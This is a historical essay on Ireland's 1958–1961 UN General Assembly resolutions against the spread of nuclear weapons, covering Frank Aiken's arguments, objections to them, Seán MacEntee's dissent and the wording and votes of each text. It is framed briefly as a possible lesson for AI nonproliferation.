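# Ireland's 1958–1961 UN resolutions on the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether small states could start an AI nonproliferation norm

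## The spread of nuclear weapons as a problem in 1958

Between 1958 and 1961 Ireland led a campaign at the United Nations to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Ireland had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry and did not want a bomb. Its minister for external affairs, Frank Aiken, proposed a draft resolution in 1958 but had to withdraw it. He tried again each year until the General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, had adopted three resolutions that Ireland initiated: 1380 in 1959, 1576 in 1960 and 1665 in 1961. Historians call these the Irish resolutions. The singular "Irish Resolution" refers to the last one, which called for an international agreement.

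That agreement came in 1968 as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear work. Almost every state now belongs.

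Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argued in a 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine that this history holds lessons for artificial intelligence because it shows that a powerful technology does not have to spread everywhere. Ireland's part in it raises the narrower question of whether a small state can start such a rule before the great powers want one. For AI, the great powers are the United States and China, and the small states with strong AI talent include Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

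### Who had the bomb and who could build one

Three states had nuclear weapons in 1958. The United States first tested one in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and Britain in 1952. France did not test one until February 1960, but Aiken (1958), in *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly*, already counted it as a member of the "nuclear club".

Diplomats spoke of the "dissemination" of nuclear weapons, meaning their spread to more states; "proliferation" replaced the word later. American officials spoke of the "fourth country" problem and, once France had tested, of the "Nth country" problem, since nobody could say how many more states would get the weapons. The CIA's internal memorandum *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957) covered the candidate countries one by one. It was an early draft that other agencies had not yet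 reviewed, but it gives a fair idea of how American officials saw those countries.

| State | Prospects of a home-built weapon, as the CIA saw them in May 1957 |
|---|---|
| Canada | Within a year of deciding to build one |
| France | In 1958 |
| Sweden | In 1961 |
| West Germany | Within five years of a decision, given access to high-grade uranium; otherwise probably within ten |
| Belgium | Within ten years |
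| Japan | Possible, if newly reported uranium deposits proved usable |
| India, Italy, Czechoslovakia, East Germany | Only with extraordinary effort and the highest priority |
| Communist China, Australia, Israel, Poland | Not without significant foreign help |

The CIA thought that, of these fourteen states, only France, Sweden and possibly China were seriously considering a weapons programme at the official level. Its analysts worried that one country's programme would lead to another's, and they thought it almost certain that West Germany would follow if France went ahead alone.

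The full intelligence estimate came out a month later, in June 1957. It found that up to ten countries were able to produce nuclear weapons on a limited scale and predicted that the number of nuclear states would grow over the next decade. William Burr, who edited the declassified papers as the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), points out that much of this was guesswork. The estimators gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb, and they did not know that France had already made its basic decisions. In 1957 they thought new nuclear states were unlikely to make general war much more probable, but by July 1958 they thought that in most cases new nuclear states would raise the chances of such a war, through local conflicts that escalated.

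Those estimates were secret, but similar numbers circulated in public. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959), a Czechoslovak delegate cited US press reports that at least twelve countries, besides the three that already had nuclear weapons, could begin producing them in about five years. The delegate refused to support the Irish draft then under discussion, so alarm about the numbers extended beyond the draft's supporters.

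There was less agreement about what counted as spread. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, the United States stationed nuclear weapons on the territory of its allies in NATO, the Western military alliance, and trained their forces to use them, but kept control of the weapons itself. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had made the allies doubt that the United States would still risk nuclear war to defend them, and sharing was meant to reassure them. It could also be seen as a way to prevent spread, because, as the CIA reasoned in its memorandum, allies who received American weapons would have less reason to build their own. The Soviet Union saw sharing as a step towards West German control of nuclear weapons, the outcome it feared most. Both superpowers therefore had reasons to dislike new nuclear states, but any rule against dissemination would have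 to deal with the American warheads in West Germany.

### Why disarmament talks were stuck

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons by international agreement was meant to solve the whole problem at once. In early 1946 an American committee proposed an international authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, so that no state could build a bomb under cover of a power programme. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added penalties. He told the UN in June 1946 that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment that no great power could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The United States would give up its stockpile only once the new authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

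Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse sequence, in which states would first sign a ban on possessing, making and using nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused any limit on the veto. Each sequence favored the country that proposed it, since Baruch's would have the Soviet Union open its territory and abandon its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have the United States disarm in return for a promise it could not check.

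The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Better drafting probably would not have saved it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. It also quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his.

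The quarrel over sequence lasted longer than the plan. From 1954 to 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated in private in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission, but they reached no settlement. Then the Soviet Union left. Hansard (1957) records a member of the British Parliament asking the foreign secretary in December about official word from Moscow that the Soviet Union would take no further part in the Commission's discussions. A conference on preventing surprise attack also broke off without agreement, in January 1959. The Western side had wanted to discuss inspection there, while the Soviet side wanted to discuss disarmament.

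By 1958 there was also a technical reason for pessimism. Aiken told the Assembly that even if the powers agreed in principle to destroy their nuclear weapons, nobody could verify that they had destroyed them all.

### The test ban

The first suggestions that governments might consider a nuclear test ban on its merits, apart from any general disarmament scheme, came in 1954, according to the United Nations' history of disarmament up to 1970. That year, the United States carried out the Bravo test in the Pacific, a fifteen-megaton explosion about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing soon afterwards.

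Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. The protest movement grew around fallout, because people could picture it in their children's food more easily than they could picture a Swedish bomb programme. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* reports that in 1958 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the real danger was the weapons, not the tests, but that public opinion demanded an end to testing.

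In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and challenged the United States and Britain to follow. Over the summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground ones down to five. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three countries agreed to open negotiations in Geneva on 31 October. Inspection was again the main obstacle. The United States wanted teams on the ground to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over sending them.

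The UN was also debating nuclear tests. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 949th Meeting* (1958), delegates in October 1958 were considering a Soviet draft, an Indian draft with eleven co-sponsors and a Western draft with seventeen sponsors, and spent the meeting arguing about whether tests should stop for good or only pause. Aiken's proposal on the spread of nuclear weapons entered this debate partly as an amendment to the Western draft.

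A test ban would have limited the spread of nuclear weapons only indirectly. It might have made a new weapons programme harder to carry out and harder to hide, but it would not have forbidden one or stopped a nuclear state from giving finished weapons to an ally. The CIA thought it conceivable that France could produce a bomb without testing. In the autumn of 1958 the test ban was getting most of the world's attention, and no great power was trying to establish a separate rule against the spread of weapons.

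### How the General Assembly works

The Security Council is the UN body that can bind states. In 1958 it had eleven members, including five permanent members with a veto: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose seat the government on Taiwan held. The first three were the only nuclear powers, so the Council could impose nothing on them against their will. The rivalry between Washington and Moscow had also deadlocked it on most large questions.

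Each state has one vote in the Assembly and none has a veto, so Ireland's vote counted as much as the Soviet Union's. But Assembly resolutions on matters such as disarmament are recommendations, which no state is legally required to follow. In 1959 Spain's delegate said there was hardly any reason to object to the Irish draft, since it would merely inform a disarmament committee of the Assembly's opinion.

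Disarmament drafts go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, where every UN member has a seat (there were 82 members in 1959). The state that submits a draft, called its sponsor, gathers support and often revises the text several times in response to criticism before the committee votes. The committee can approve a draft by a simple majority. The full Assembly then votes on it, and important questions need a two-thirds majority. Either body can vote by roll call, in which countries vote in alphabetical order, starting with one the chair draws by lot, and each government's vote is recorded.

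The single Irish paragraph that the committee voted on in 1958 passed with 37 in favour, none against and 44 abstaining. It could pass even though most delegations abstained, because abstentions count on neither side. A delegation can abstain to spare an ally embarrassment, or to register doubt about a text whose purpose is hard to oppose in public. France abstained on the Irish draft of 1959 and explained its reasons at some length.

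The Assembly can also adopt a text by acclamation, without a vote, if no state objects. A government with misgivings must then either object alone or let the text through. Acclamation makes a resolution appear to have universal consent and hides how willingly states consented. Mervyn O'Driscoll, a historian at University College Cork, writes in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* that Ireland used this procedure in 1961 to get round French objections.

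O'Driscoll describes the Assembly of these years as a place where small powers could shape global debate while the Council was deadlocked. Small states claimed that role openly. In October 1958, Hungary's delegate argued that bystanders could judge a great power's proposal more objectively than the power that made it, if they set aside their own alliances. The delegate did not meet this condition, and spent most of the speech attacking the United States and praising the Soviet Union, Hungary's patron.

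The UN was an incomplete forum for this problem because Communist China and West Germany, widely considered among the states most likely to acquire nuclear weapons, were not members. Aiken acknowledged in 1958 that any agreement would need special arrangements to include such states.

### Timeline, 1957–1970

- June 1957: US intelligence agencies issue their first full estimate of which "fourth countries" could build nuclear weapons.
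- September 1957: Aiken attends the General Assembly and proposes that foreign forces draw back in central Europe.
- March 1958: The Soviet Union announces a halt to its nuclear tests.
- 19 September 1958: Aiken asks the Assembly to keep the nuclear club at its present size.
- 17 October 1958: Aiken presents Ireland's first draft resolution on dissemination.
- 31 October 1958: Ireland settles for a First Committee vote on one paragraph and gives up the rest of its draft.
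- 31 October 1958: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain open test-ban talks in Geneva.
- November 1959: The Assembly adopts Resolution 1380.
- February 1960: France tests its first nuclear weapon.
- December 1960: The Assembly adopts Resolution 1576.
- January 1961: John F. Kennedy succeeds Eisenhower as US president.
- September 1961: The Soviet Union resumes nuclear testing, and the United States follows.
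- December 1961: The Assembly adopts Resolution 1665, the Irish Resolution, by acclamation.
- March 1962: The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), with American and Soviet co-chairs, starts work in Geneva.
- August 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty banning all but underground tests.
- October 1964: China tests its first nuclear weapon.
- 1965: Negotiations on a nonproliferation treaty begin in earnest in Geneva.
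- February 1967: Latin American states open the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which makes their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, for signature.
- July 1968: The NPT opens for signature.
- March 1970: The NPT enters into force.

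## The argument Frank Aiken made, and the objections to it

Aiken made his case in two speeches in autumn 1958. The first, to the full Assembly on 19 September, also covered troop withdrawals from central Europe, world poverty and a possible world central bank. In the second, to the First Committee on 17 October, he discussed only nuclear weapons and answered the objections he expected. The Irish government issued the second speech as *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* (1958).

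### Stop the spread first, disarm later

Aiken started from the deadlock over disarmament. In September he told the Assembly that it was "quite vain" to expect complete nuclear disarmament soon, because the largest powers would not agree to it until they were certain they no longer needed the weapons for their defence. He thought the best hope for the time being was a stable stalemate, in which each great power knew that starting a general war would mean its own destruction. He wanted to keep this "Pax Atomica" going while the UN built a world order based on law. He compared the policy to the way bees cover an intruder with wax because they cannot throw it out.

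The stalemate depended on who had the weapons. In October Aiken described the existing owners as a few highly developed states with large cities, which had much to lose and little to gain from a nuclear war and whose rivals could strike back. He expected the bomb to eventually reach states with much less to lose, because every military invention becomes simpler and cheaper with time. A new owner might also gain a "temporary but enormous advantage" over its enemies and be tempted to exploit it. Aiken said that only a truce or a deadlock was holding back several bitter regional conflicts, and either could break down if one side got the bomb. Later, as the weapons became portable, revolutionary groups would get them too.

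Finally, Aiken argued that these local dangers also threatened the great powers. They usually back one side or another in local wars and revolutions, so a nuclear weapon used in one could draw them in. If "a small and desperate country" used a single obsolete bomb of the Hiroshima type to settle a local quarrel, it could set off a worldwide thermonuclear war. If that is right, the great powers cannot rely on deterring each other, and a rule against the spread of nuclear weapons is in their own interest.

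In September Aiken proposed that the nuclear powers first pledge not to supply nuclear weapons to anyone else. The Assembly would then ask all other states not to make or acquire them. Finally, those states would sign a convention binding them to this and accept UN supervision of their civilian nuclear work. Aiken admitted that he was asking the larger non-nuclear powers to sacrifice more than small states. He suggested that governments imagine a nuclear war had broken out and ask themselves whether they would regret having refused.

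Aiken's goal was still to abolish nuclear weapons, and he wanted the ban to last until abolition made it unnecessary. He thought each new nuclear state would make abolition harder to negotiate. He called the failure of the Baruch Plan a great tragedy and warned that after another twelve years without limits, the problem might be beyond anyone's power to solve.

### Does the danger grow in geometric progression?

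Aiken claimed, without giving figures, that the danger "seems likely to increase in geometric progression" rather than in proportion to the number of nuclear states. In a geometric progression, each number is the previous one multiplied by the same factor, as in 3, 6, 12, 24.

One way to illustrate this, though not Aiken's own, is to count the pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war with each other. With *n* nuclear states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the three nuclear states of 1958 made three pairs. If the twelve other countries in press reports of the time had joined them, there would have been fifteen nuclear states and 105 pairs. Five times as many states would have made thirty-five times as many pairs, so Aiken was right that the danger could rise faster than the number of nuclear states.

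But the number of pairs grows quadratically, not geometrically. The fourth state doubles it, from three to six, while the sixteenth raises it by only a seventh, from 105 to 120. If the danger doubled with every new nuclear state, twelve more states would multiply it by 4,096.

The count also treats all pairs alike, although the United States and Britain were never likely to bomb each other. Aiken needs his claims about the new owners to show that the danger grows faster than quadratically. If they have worse quarrels and less to lose, each new pair may be more dangerous than the ones before it. The spread of bombs may also lead more states to seek them. According to the NuclearPolicy101 lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), Aiken warned in 1959 of an atomic "sauve-qui-peut", or every man for himself, in which states that despaired of collective safety would each seek a bomb.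 Both arguments are claims about how governments behave, and counting pairs cannot settle them.

Nine states, which form 36 pairs, have nuclear weapons today, and no state has used them in war since 1945. This is only weak evidence against Aiken's steeper forecasts, because the weapons spread much more slowly than he feared and no revolutionary group is known to have one.

### Would new owners be more reckless?

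When Aiken spoke, there was already an opposing view, which its supporters called finite deterrence. As *International Nuclear Controls* explains it, a small state with a few nuclear weapons could not win a war against a large one but could destroy enough of its cities to make an attack not worthwhile. The French strategist Pierre Gallois published an early version in November 1958, a few weeks after Aiken's second speech. Supporters of finite deterrence worried less about new nuclear states than about the superpowers' growing arsenals, which they thought raised the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

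The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of this case in 1981, in an essay subtitled "More May Be Better". He argued that governments go to war when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that nuclear weapons make the possible loss enormous and easy to foresee. In his view, a small arsenal is enough to deter, since an attacker can rarely be sure of destroying all of it, and weak states have particular reason to be careful, because a few bombs could destroy them. He therefore expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make states more cautious.

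Scott Sagan, also an American political scientist, replied in the 1990s that nuclear weapons are controlled by military organisations with their own routines and interests, not by governments acting as single rational actors. He argued that officers may favour attacking a rival before it can build a bomb. They may also fail to protect their weapons against a first strike, or run them in ways that invite accidents. Sagan thought these problems would be worse in new nuclear states where civilians had little control over the armed forces. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in Kashmir. Sagan took the war as evidence that nuclear weapons do not prevent wars, while Waltz thought it showed that they keep wars small.

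Aiken's claim that small states have less to lose looks weak in light of this debate, because a small country can lose everything to a handful of bombs, and its rulers presumably know it. His point about a temporary advantage holds up better. Waltz's argument works best once both sides have arsenals that can survive an attack, and the period before that is dangerous. In 1962 Aiken developed the point by comparing the sudden appearance of nuclear weapons in a new state to "pushing a gun through a neighbor's window", which the neighbours might treat as an act of war. In 1981, the year of Waltz's essay, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Waltz's argument is also a weak reply to Aiken's point about revolutionary groups, because deterrence works poorly against a group with no territory to strike.

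### The objections Aiken expected

In October Aiken said that hardly anyone would deny the danger, but that people would disagree about the remedy. He listed four objections to his proposals, apart from the complaint that they did not go far enough.

#### Inequality between states

A rule that left some states with nuclear weapons and others without them seemed to contradict the equality of UN members. Aiken replied that choosing not to exercise a right, like signing any other convention, does not reduce a state's sovereignty. He denied wanting to establish a principle that some states had a right to nuclear weapons and others did not.

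This is sound as far as it goes, and it suited the temporary, voluntary measure he was proposing that day, but a rule can be unequal even when states consent to it. Aiken had been franker about what he was asking for a month earlier, in September, when he spoke of the Assembly recognising the "privileged status" of the nuclear powers as the only countries entitled to the weapons, and urged the rest to accept that condition as permanent.

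Aiken suspected that governments' real worry, which they seldom stated, was prestige. He argued that true prestige would now go to countries that had the skill and resources to build nuclear weapons and chose not to. The world's admiration would give them more influence. Ireland could not earn prestige this way because it could not have built a bomb, so the argument was aimed at countries that could have, such as Canada and Sweden.

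India's experience counts against this argument. In 1967 its external affairs minister complained that India could have exploded a bomb as China had, and that its restraint had only made it a non-nuclear power "which will have to suffer all the disadvantages". China would enter the treaty as a recognised nuclear state. India's government valued that status more than any admiration India had won for its restraint, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

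#### Harm to alliances

One objection was that nuclear powers might one day want to give weapons to their allies, and a ban would stop them. Aiken called this hypothetical, because no nuclear power had yet found it necessary to put its weapons under the control of a non-nuclear ally. He thought the reason was plain, since alliances are temporary and an ally would keep the weapons after the alliance ended. Even if a transfer brought some military advantage, he argued, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was worth more, especially since military advantage would mean little in a nuclear war. Three years later, he was still pointing out that the nuclear powers had kept control of their weapons. Seán Ronan, an Irish official who worked on the campaign in New York, wrote in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1961) that Aiken credited them with doing so despite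 pressure from their allies.

The objection was less hypothetical than Aiken made it sound. In 1957 the Western powers had proposed a ban on transfers with an exception for self-defence, so they had at least thought about handing weapons over. American control could also be loose in practice. *International Nuclear Controls* mentions a congressional investigation that found German aircraft fuelled, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off immediately. Aiken's comparison of drawbacks and benefits was reasonable, but it could not reassure a NATO government that doubted the American guarantee and wanted more say over the weapons on its soil. His position did still allow those governments to host American weapons, since he objected only to giving up control of them.

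#### Whether a test ban would be enough

In reply to the suggestion that a test ban might keep new states from building a bomb, Aiken said that a state with enough scientific skill could build up a stockpile without testing and be practically certain that the weapons would work. A state could also receive weapons from a country that had already tested them.

This is his most convincing reply. He was right about the simplest kind of home-built weapon. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design in a full explosion, and South Africa later built six uranium bombs without a nuclear test. "Practical certainty" is too strong for more complicated designs, above all hydrogen bombs, but Aiken was worried about small, crude bombs, which needed the least testing.

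#### Breaches nobody could detect

Aiken conceded that this objection had more substance than the others. He accepted that there was probably no sure way to detect, for example, the secret delivery of a weapon to an ally. But he argued that such a delivery would be against the supplier's own interests. If the ally ever used the weapon, the world would find out, and the supplier would suffer "a propaganda defeat of the first magnitude". More fundamentally, a nuclear power would lose some of its own power and influence by giving weapons away.

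The second reason is the better one, and it helps explain why no nuclear power is known to have given another state full control of a finished weapon. It is much less persuasive as a reason not to help another state build one. According to *International Nuclear Controls*, France was already assisting Israel's effort to acquire nuclear weapons in 1959. France had not promised anyone that it would withhold such help, but the case shows that a government could see an advantage in giving it, which Aiken found hard to imagine.

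His answer also barely addresses the risk that a state could promise not to build weapons and then make them secretly. The UN supervision he had suggested in September would have reduced some of that risk, but he left it out of his October proposals. The NPT later brought in inspections, but even these missed much of Iraq's secret programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### Seán MacEntee's dissent

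Seán MacEntee, the minister for health and deputy prime minister, made the fullest attack on the proposal from inside the Irish government. In *Nuclear Weapons* (MacEntee, 1961), a statement to his colleagues dated 5 January 1961, he recommended that Ireland let the matter drop.

He first objected that the proposal divided UN members into two classes and denied one class, mostly the weaker states, a right that the other already had. He called this the doctrine that "might is right". Aiken's answer that renunciation was voluntary did not persuade him, because the rich and powerful states that had already developed the bomb would give up nothing they possessed.

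MacEntee next attacked the premise that new owners would be less responsible. He argued that nuclear weapons were so expensive and so difficult to operate that only advanced countries were likely to have them, and he saw no reason to trust Sweden, Denmark or the Netherlands less than Russia or the United States. He did not defend the good sense of poor countries. He gave the Congolese as his example of an impulsive people, and his argument depended on poor countries never getting the bomb. China, Pakistan and North Korea later got it, so MacEntee was wrong on this point and Aiken was right.

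He also thought nobody could enforce the rule, because no one could stop a great power from arming its allies, and the UN could hardly prevent India or Pakistan from following if Communist China got the bomb. His forecast for Asia was good. China tested a bomb in 1964, India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and neither India nor Pakistan has joined the NPT. He was less accurate about Europe. He expected West Germany to follow France, and he wrote as if Britain did not yet have the bomb.

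Ireland's success in the Assembly did not impress him either. He thought the nearly unanimous support was cynical, and that governments did not bother to argue or vote against a proposal they expected to come to nothing. No other European state had co-sponsored it, and its value as a "gimmick" for attracting attention was running out. This was a fair reading in early 1961, since governments could support an Assembly recommendation without giving up much. The NPT proved him wrong about the outcome, though not necessarily about why governments had voted as they did.

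O'Driscoll writes in the Wilson Center essay that MacEntee's critique foreshadowed later criticism of the NPT. This is most true of his complaint about inequality. *International Nuclear Controls* quotes Egypt's delegate in 1966 objecting that the non-nuclear countries would renounce their rights in law while the nuclear stockpiles remained indefinitely. China said in 1967 that other states must keep their freedom to develop nuclear weapons against American and Soviet threats. MacEntee had also doubted that the existing owners were any more responsible than other states. India's delegate went further in 1966, arguing that the dangers of spread "pale into the background" beside the superpowers' own arms race. Waltz later raised the same doubt as MacEntee when defending new nuclear states.

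MacEntee wanted to abandon the idea, but most of these governments wanted something in return for accepting it. Egypt asked for a definite commitment on the nuclear powers' existing weapons, Brazil for guarantees against nuclear blackmail, and India for unrestricted development of civilian nuclear energy. Aiken had resisted making superpower disarmament a condition. He thought the world had "managed to live with" the danger from the superpowers "for a number of years" and could still avoid the danger from new nuclear states.

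### Who had proposed it before

*International Nuclear Controls* traces much of Aiken's reasoning about the spread of nuclear weapons to American studies. These include the National Planning Association's *1970 Without Arms Control* of May 1958, which warned that each new nuclear state would make arms control harder. Aiken quoted such work in his later speeches but named none of it in those of 1958, so its influence on the earlier speeches is harder to show.

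India claimed to have raised the problem of wider dissemination before Ireland did. Ronan reports that in 1961 the Indian delegate, in a speech Ronan found rather condescending, said that Krishna Menon, India's longtime spokesman at the UN, had brought the problem to the Disarmament Commission in 1956. Menon did address the Commission that July. But Hansard (1956) describes his proposal as a suspension of hydrogen bomb tests, which the Commission passed to its subcommittee without a vote. According to a UN record from 1957, the Commission lavishly praised India's case but took no action on it.

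India's 1956 memorandum listed four first steps: a halt to tests, the dismantling of some bombs, a declaration by the nuclear powers that they would make no more, and the publication of military budgets. Menon may well have mentioned the danger of nuclear weapons spreading when he argued for these steps. But the four steps did not include a request that states without nuclear weapons remain without them.

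The American proposals of 1957 came much closer. In late May, the US Delegation's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee* set out a draft agreement under which every signatory except the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not make, acquire or possess nuclear weapons. Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, then put the idea to the Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen described it as a voluntary renunciation in return for mutual benefits and added that it would still allow nuclear sharing.

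A Department of State position paper of June 1957 went further and included both halves of the later bargain. It proposed that states without nuclear weapons would not manufacture them, and that no party would transfer them out of its control or accept them, except for use in self-defence. American officials then deleted the promise not to manufacture.

On 29 August 1957 the United States, Britain, France and Canada gave the UN subcommittee a working paper that kept the ban on transfers and the exception for self-defence. James Lay, the executive secretary of the US National Security Council, circulated the text with his *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957). The ban would start only when the parties stopped producing nuclear material for weapons, which would itself have made it very hard for a new state to build a bomb. The paper also proposed troop cuts, a test suspension and inspection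 against surprise attack, and the four governments declared its provisions "inseparable".

Stassen noted in a report, which Lay also circulated, that both Western-aligned and Soviet-bloc countries had criticised this condition at the Assembly. He wanted to break up the package and separately offer a test suspension, inspection zones, a study of outer space and a new control organisation. He hoped the test suspension would discourage other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but he did not suggest a separate agreement against their transfer or manufacture.

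O'Driscoll is too generous in saying that Aiken was primarily responsible for originating the idea of nonproliferation. American officials had written down both pledges, and the distinction between stationing a weapon abroad and giving up control of it, more than a year before Aiken's speeches. Ireland's contribution was to take the two pledges out of the disarmament package, drop the exception for self-defence and argue that they were worth having even if the great powers agreed on nothing else. Ireland also brought them from a five-country subcommittee to the General Assembly, as a proposal from a state that would itself have to do without the bomb. The separation was still incomplete in October 1958, when Aiken's first written version of the pledges would have applied only during the test-ban talks and any suspension of tests that followed.

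## The wording of the four texts, and how each vote went

Each autumn from 1958 to 1961, Ireland proposed to the General Assembly a new version of the same two pledges, that nuclear states would not pass on their weapons and that other states would not acquire any. The versions differed in who had to act, how soon, and who would check compliance. Some governments that supported one version abstained on the next.

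An Assembly resolution has a preamble, in which the Assembly gives its reasons and beliefs, and operative paragraphs, in which it asks someone to do something. A government can often accept a phrase it dislikes if the phrase is in the preamble, where nobody has to act on it. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Text | Nuclear states | Other states | For how long | Inspection | Result |
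|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish draft, October 1958 | Nothing yet; a commission would study the danger | Nothing yet | Commission to report to the next Assembly | Not mentioned | One paragraph passed in committee, 37–0–44; Ireland withdrew the draft |
| Irish amendments to the Western draft on nuclear tests, October 1958 | Not supply the weapons to other states | Not start making them | During the test-ban talks and any suspension of tests that followed | Not mentioned | The committee approved the Western draft without them |
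| Resolution 1380, November 1959 | Not hand over control of the weapons, under an agreement that a disarmament committee would consider | Not make them, under the same agreement | Not stated | Part of the agreement to be considered | 68–0–12 |
| Resolution 1576, December 1960 | Not give up control of the weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, starting at once | Not make or acquire them, starting at once | Until governments negotiated a permanent agreement | None for the immediate pledges; the permanent agreement would have it | 68–0–26 |
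| Resolution 1665, December 1961 | Try to conclude an agreement with the same two promises | Try to conclude an agreement not to make the weapons or acquire control of them | Not stated; no promise applied until there was an agreement | Mentioned only in the preamble | Acclamation |

The word "control" has two meanings in these texts. It means checking that states keep their promises in "inspection and control", and power over the weapons themselves in "control of nuclear weapons". Most of the arguments were about the second meaning.

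### One paragraph in 1958

Ireland's own draft of October 1958 was modest. It opened with two paragraphs on the aims of disarmament and the danger of more nuclear states, and would have set up a commission to study that danger. The pledges were in the amendments Aiken offered to the Western draft on nuclear tests. He said he had added a time limit to match that draft and to attract as much support as possible.

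The amendments had two awkward phrases. The nuclear powers were not to "supply" other states with nuclear weapons, which could be taken to cover the American warheads that NATO allies were training to use. States "not now producing" such weapons were not to start, and France, still more than a year from its first test, had reason to think this was aimed at it.

The First Committee met at 8:30 p.m. on 31 October, the day the test-ban talks opened in Geneva, with many disarmament drafts to consider. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 970th Meeting* (1958), a motion to close the debate on nuclear tests failed with 27 votes for, 27 against and 27 abstentions. Aiken moved to adjourn so that delegations could study the Irish draft in detail, and lost by 36 votes to 26.

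He then defended the draft, arguing that stopping tests carried security risks for the nuclear powers that a rule against dissemination did not. Some delegates thought it undemocratic to distinguish between nuclear powers and everyone else. He asked them whether they would prefer an "atomic democracy" in which every state had the bomb.

Ireland asked for a roll call on paragraph 2 alone, which would have the Assembly recognise only that more states might acquire nuclear weapons, and that this would raise tension and make disarmament harder. The paragraph passed with no votes against, although more delegations abstained than supported it. Venezuela and the United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria, were among those in favour. Britain seems to have abstained. In UK Parliament (1959), a British minister said that the government sympathised with Ireland's aims but did not think the proposal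 would achieve them, and an MP then asked whether Britain had not abstained.

Aiken withdrew the rest of the draft. In the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959), the record of a question in the Irish parliament the following May, he gave four reasons. The vote had achieved his main purpose of having the danger recognised. A further vote on how to study the danger would have divided governments that agreed on the principle. A new Disarmament Commission could take up the proposals. Many governments had not had time to study the proposals and might have voted no, which would have made later agreement harder.

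The last reason is the most convincing, because it fits his attempt to adjourn the meeting. His claim to have achieved his main purpose was generous, since fewer than half the UN's members had voted for a statement that the danger existed. But no government had voted against it. When Frederick Boland, Ireland's permanent representative at the UN, asked for a place on the 1959 agenda, he reported in *The Prevention of the Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1959) Ireland's satisfaction that recognition of the danger had gone "unopposed". Aiken put the same paragraph into the preamble of his next draft, although he admitted that he was not completely happy with its wording.

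### Resolution 1380 and the word "control"

In 1959 Ireland asked only for a study. The Assembly suggested in Resolution 1380 that the Ten-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a new negotiating body of five NATO and five Soviet-bloc states, consider how to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. One option was an international agreement, subject to inspection, under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make them.

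The word "control" had replaced the previous year's "supply." The United States could now keep warheads in West Germany or Turkey without breaking the proposed rule, as long as it did not give its ally the power to use them independently. This made the text much easier for NATO to accept, as the Soviet bloc saw immediately. According to the United Nations record of the committee's debate, the Bulgarian delegate pointed out that the Irish wording would even let a nuclear power open new nuclear bases abroad. He thought the real danger lay in open transfers to allies, not the secret ones that Ireland wanted to prevent. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, argued that Ireland was tacitly approving those weapons by ignoring them.

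Aiken replied that he had deliberately limited his subject, as others had before him. Poland's 1957 proposal for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in central Europe had not mentioned foreign bases either. This was a fair answer to the charge of incompleteness, but it did not address Kuznetsov's point, because the Soviet Union objected to one particular kind of spread and Ireland had chosen a word that did not cover it.

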